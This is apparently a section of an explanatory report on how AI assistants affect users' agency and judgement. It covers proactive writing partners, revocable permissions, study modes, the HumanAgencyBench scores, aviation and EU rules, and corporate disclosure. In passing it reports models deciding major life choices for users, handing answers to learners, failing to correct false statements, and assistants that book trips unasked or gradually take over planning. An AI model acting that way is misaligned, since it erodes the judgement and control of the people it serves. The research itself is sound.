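Users can also decide in advance when an assistant may offer help. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and Cornell, 16 employees of a large software company wrote for a week with AI "partners" they had set up themselves. The writers gave each partner a role, such as finding evidence, and chose what could prompt it: a pause, the end of a sentence or a text selection. They also described when its help would be useful, for instance when their argument covered only one side. If the draft fitted the description, a small tag appeared in the margin and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it. Clicking it brought up a question, and the writer could then ask the partner to write something.

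The partners made 1,100 unrequested offers. Writers ignored 58% of them, used 20% as inspiration and responded to 22% by asking the partner to write. They were more likely to ignore offers that followed a pause (64%), since people often pause to think. When an offer came after they had selected text, which is close to making a request, they asked the partner to write 54% of the time.

This arrangement lets the user, and not only the company, help set the threshold for when an assistant should interrupt. It also leaves her to notice some things herself. To set up a partner, writers had to picture the finished piece or work out where they usually got stuck. Several thought that writers would rely too much on a partner that offered to write text with every suggestion.

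Writers had to spend time on settings, and they used about two-thirds of the partners they created in only one session. Questions were also less useful to people who didn't know enough to answer them. One writer pointed out that if she had missed something, the partner needed to tell her what it was. The woman's son would often have this problem. The study had no comparison group and did not measure skill or dependence.

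People also differ in which parts of a task they want to keep for themselves. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), which combines a research review with interviews, found that academics cared most about controlling planning and ideas, while creative writers cared more about wording and revision. It recommends that the AI suggest changes rather than edit the text directly, and that writers have switches to change how much it does in the whole document or one part.

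For an assistant that books trips or sends messages, the corresponding control is permission. Ferreira distinguishes the authority granted by a standing, revocable mandate from the power to run the system or shut it down, which a company may hold. The woman could therefore withdraw permission to book trips while the company kept the assistant running. Ferreira also calls for a record of when the assistant deliberately held back, to help her judge whether it was too cautious or too eager.

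Ferreira works at an AI company and reports no tests of the idea. One weakness is that people have to remember to withdraw a permission. A permission that expired every January would at least prompt the woman to reconsider, although she might renew it without reading it.

### Study modes and reflection

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released study modes, in which a chatbot asks questions and gives hints instead of immediately giving the answer. The trial of a guarded tutor in Turkey suggests that such limits can prevent a loss of learning. But the researchers assigned students to the tutor, whereas a student at home can turn off study mode when homework is due.

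In Su and colleagues' experiment, the tutoring chatbot used a version of the instructions behind Google's Guided Learning. Of the 98 people who unlocked the ordinary chatbot by arguing, only 46 sent it a message. But they had started in the tutoring mode and had to choose to leave it, so the default probably helped keep them there, and no grade depended on the essay. The chess students, by contrast, kept requesting the best move even though they knew that doing so was bad for their game. People may be more willing to stay in a study mode than to resist an answer they can get with one click.

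In 2026 Anthropic also introduced a feature that lets users reflect on how they use Claude. Looking back might reveal problems people miss during a conversation, since Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to disapprove of a conversation only once they seemed to have acted against their own values. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly deal with single exchanges and can miss patterns that develop over time. It also thinks changes to the model are unlikely to be enough, so users need to learn to recognise when they are giving up their own judgement.

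A reflection feature can help only if people open it and then change what they do. The best test would be to offer it to a random half of users and compare how much the two groups delegate some months later. Counting visits would mostly identify people who already worry about their use of the platform.

### Scoring how assistants treat a user's agency

Customers and regulators could put more pressure on companies if they could compare assistants. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for six kinds of behaviour that may support a user's agency. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and automated filters selected 500 good and varied ones. Another model then marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for every fault on a list. For example, when a student asked for help without being told the answer,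 a reply lost seven points for giving the answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out essential information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | States an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false statement in a detailed message | 39.6% |
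| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25%), where Meta's did best (56%). Anthropic's models averaged 60% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 26% for OpenAI's and 18% for xAI's. Several recent models asked clarifying questions much more often than most of their predecessors, but newer models weren't always better. Claude's score for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% in version 3.5 to between 12% and 24% in version 4. Anthropic evidently knew how to produce the behaviour, so a technical limit doesn't explain the fall.

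Sturgeon and colleagues don't want developers to treat the scores as a target. An experienced user may leave out a detail because she would rather have a quick answer than a question. Some people want an AI companion and may not regard it as a loss of agency. Supporting someone's agency can also be dangerous, for instance if he wants to attack computer systems. People also disagree on how to score the replies. When 468 people assessed a sample of them, the AI marker's scores matched their average more closely than their own scores matched one another.

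The benchmark also scores only single replies to single messages, so it can't assess an assistant that books a trip unasked or one that gradually takes over planning a person's weekends. Most of the models it tested are now out of date. A similar benchmark for anticipatory platforms could give a model several months of a person's messages and check which decisions it left to that person.

### What the rules require

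Aviation comes closest to requiring people to practise. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand, and encouraged but did not require them to let pilots do it more often in suitable conditions. In 2016 the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew manually. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable, a problem that the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues handled badly.

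Such training is expensive, but airlines already have simulators and examiners, and a pilot's mistake can kill hundreds of people. Few travellers would accept a law that made them plan some of their holidays themselves. Aviation's training rules are therefore a better model for doctors and engineers who use AI than for people who use it at home.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. The rule targets the first step of anticipation, inferring what a person needs. But the law doesn't make this version the default, and people may have to keep choosing it. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed, because Facebook and Instagram kept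 returning them to the profiled one. The option may also do little for someone whose views a feed has already changed, judging by Gauthier and colleagues' results on X.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a hidden instruction to push a ruinous investment, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a feed that gradually makes someone fonder of beaches, since the feed need not deceive them and the harm is hard to identify.

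A separate part of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. An ordinary booking assistant doesn't count as high-risk. Even where the duty applies, awareness may not be enough, since warning people about a slanted autocomplete didn't stop it from changing their views. A stricter rule could require companies to plant errors and report how many their staff catch.

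The planned Digital Fairness Act could reach everyday products more directly. The European Commission says the Act would address manipulative interface design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to approve the proposal before it became law.

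### What large companies disclose

Few large companies publicly mention these risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), the team behind the Delphi study of AI experts, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the top 100, 6% acknowledged the risk of over-reliance or unsafe use, and 4% the loss of human agency, while 41% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 32% mentioned no AI risk. Every company that mentioned a loss of agency was in the information sector, which includes software and web search. For the largest 1,000 companies, the estimates are 1.5% for over-reliance or unsafe use and 0.4% for loss of agency.

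The study counted any statement that a risk exists or is relevant, even if the company was doing nothing about it. A company can also manage a risk without mentioning it in public. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers that weren't listed on a stock exchange. Still, an investor who wanted to know whether a travel company's assistant was making customers dependent on it would usually find no information about this.

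Requiring disclosure can change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they had to report them. But lost judgement is much harder to measure than emissions. A useful report on anticipatory platforms would need figures such as the share of tasks the system started, or how often users caught planted errors.

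### Who would add friction

The maker of an assistant has little reason to add friction, such as asking the user to think first, if a rival offers the same service without it. Vinge made this argument about safety rules, and it applies at least as well here. Users notice the interruption immediately, but may not notice for years that they have kept a skill. Friction may also reduce a company's income directly. A travel site that earns commission on each booking loses a sale if a customer decides during the pause to stay at home.

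Schools have good reason to want students to practise without AI, because students take exams without it. Employers also benefit from such practice, but only if their staff stay long enough. Suppose practice costs a firm £500 a year for each worker and, from the third year, prevents £2,000 a year in mistakes. If a worker stays five years, the firm spends £2,500 and saves £6,000. If she leaves after two, the firm has spent £1,000 and her next employer gets the benefit. An industry-wide rule, like the FAA's training requirement, helps to solve this problem because every firm pays for practice and can hire people who practised elsewhere.

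People might also choose friction for themselves, as they do when they set time limits on apps. A company that sells subscriptions could offer this more easily than one that depends on commission or advertising. *Drag or Traction* points out that designers have paid little attention to who bears the burden of friction, and suggests that the AI could share it, for example by offering an explanation on request.

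Having to argue first may bother users less than companies fear. In Su and colleagues' experiment, people who had to do this were no less satisfied with their essays, but they were being paid to finish the task. A company could learn more by turning on such a step for new customers and counting how many still used it after six months. Adults could reasonably decide for themselves whether to keep it, but a parent or teacher may have to decide for the woman's son, who has not yet learned to plan.
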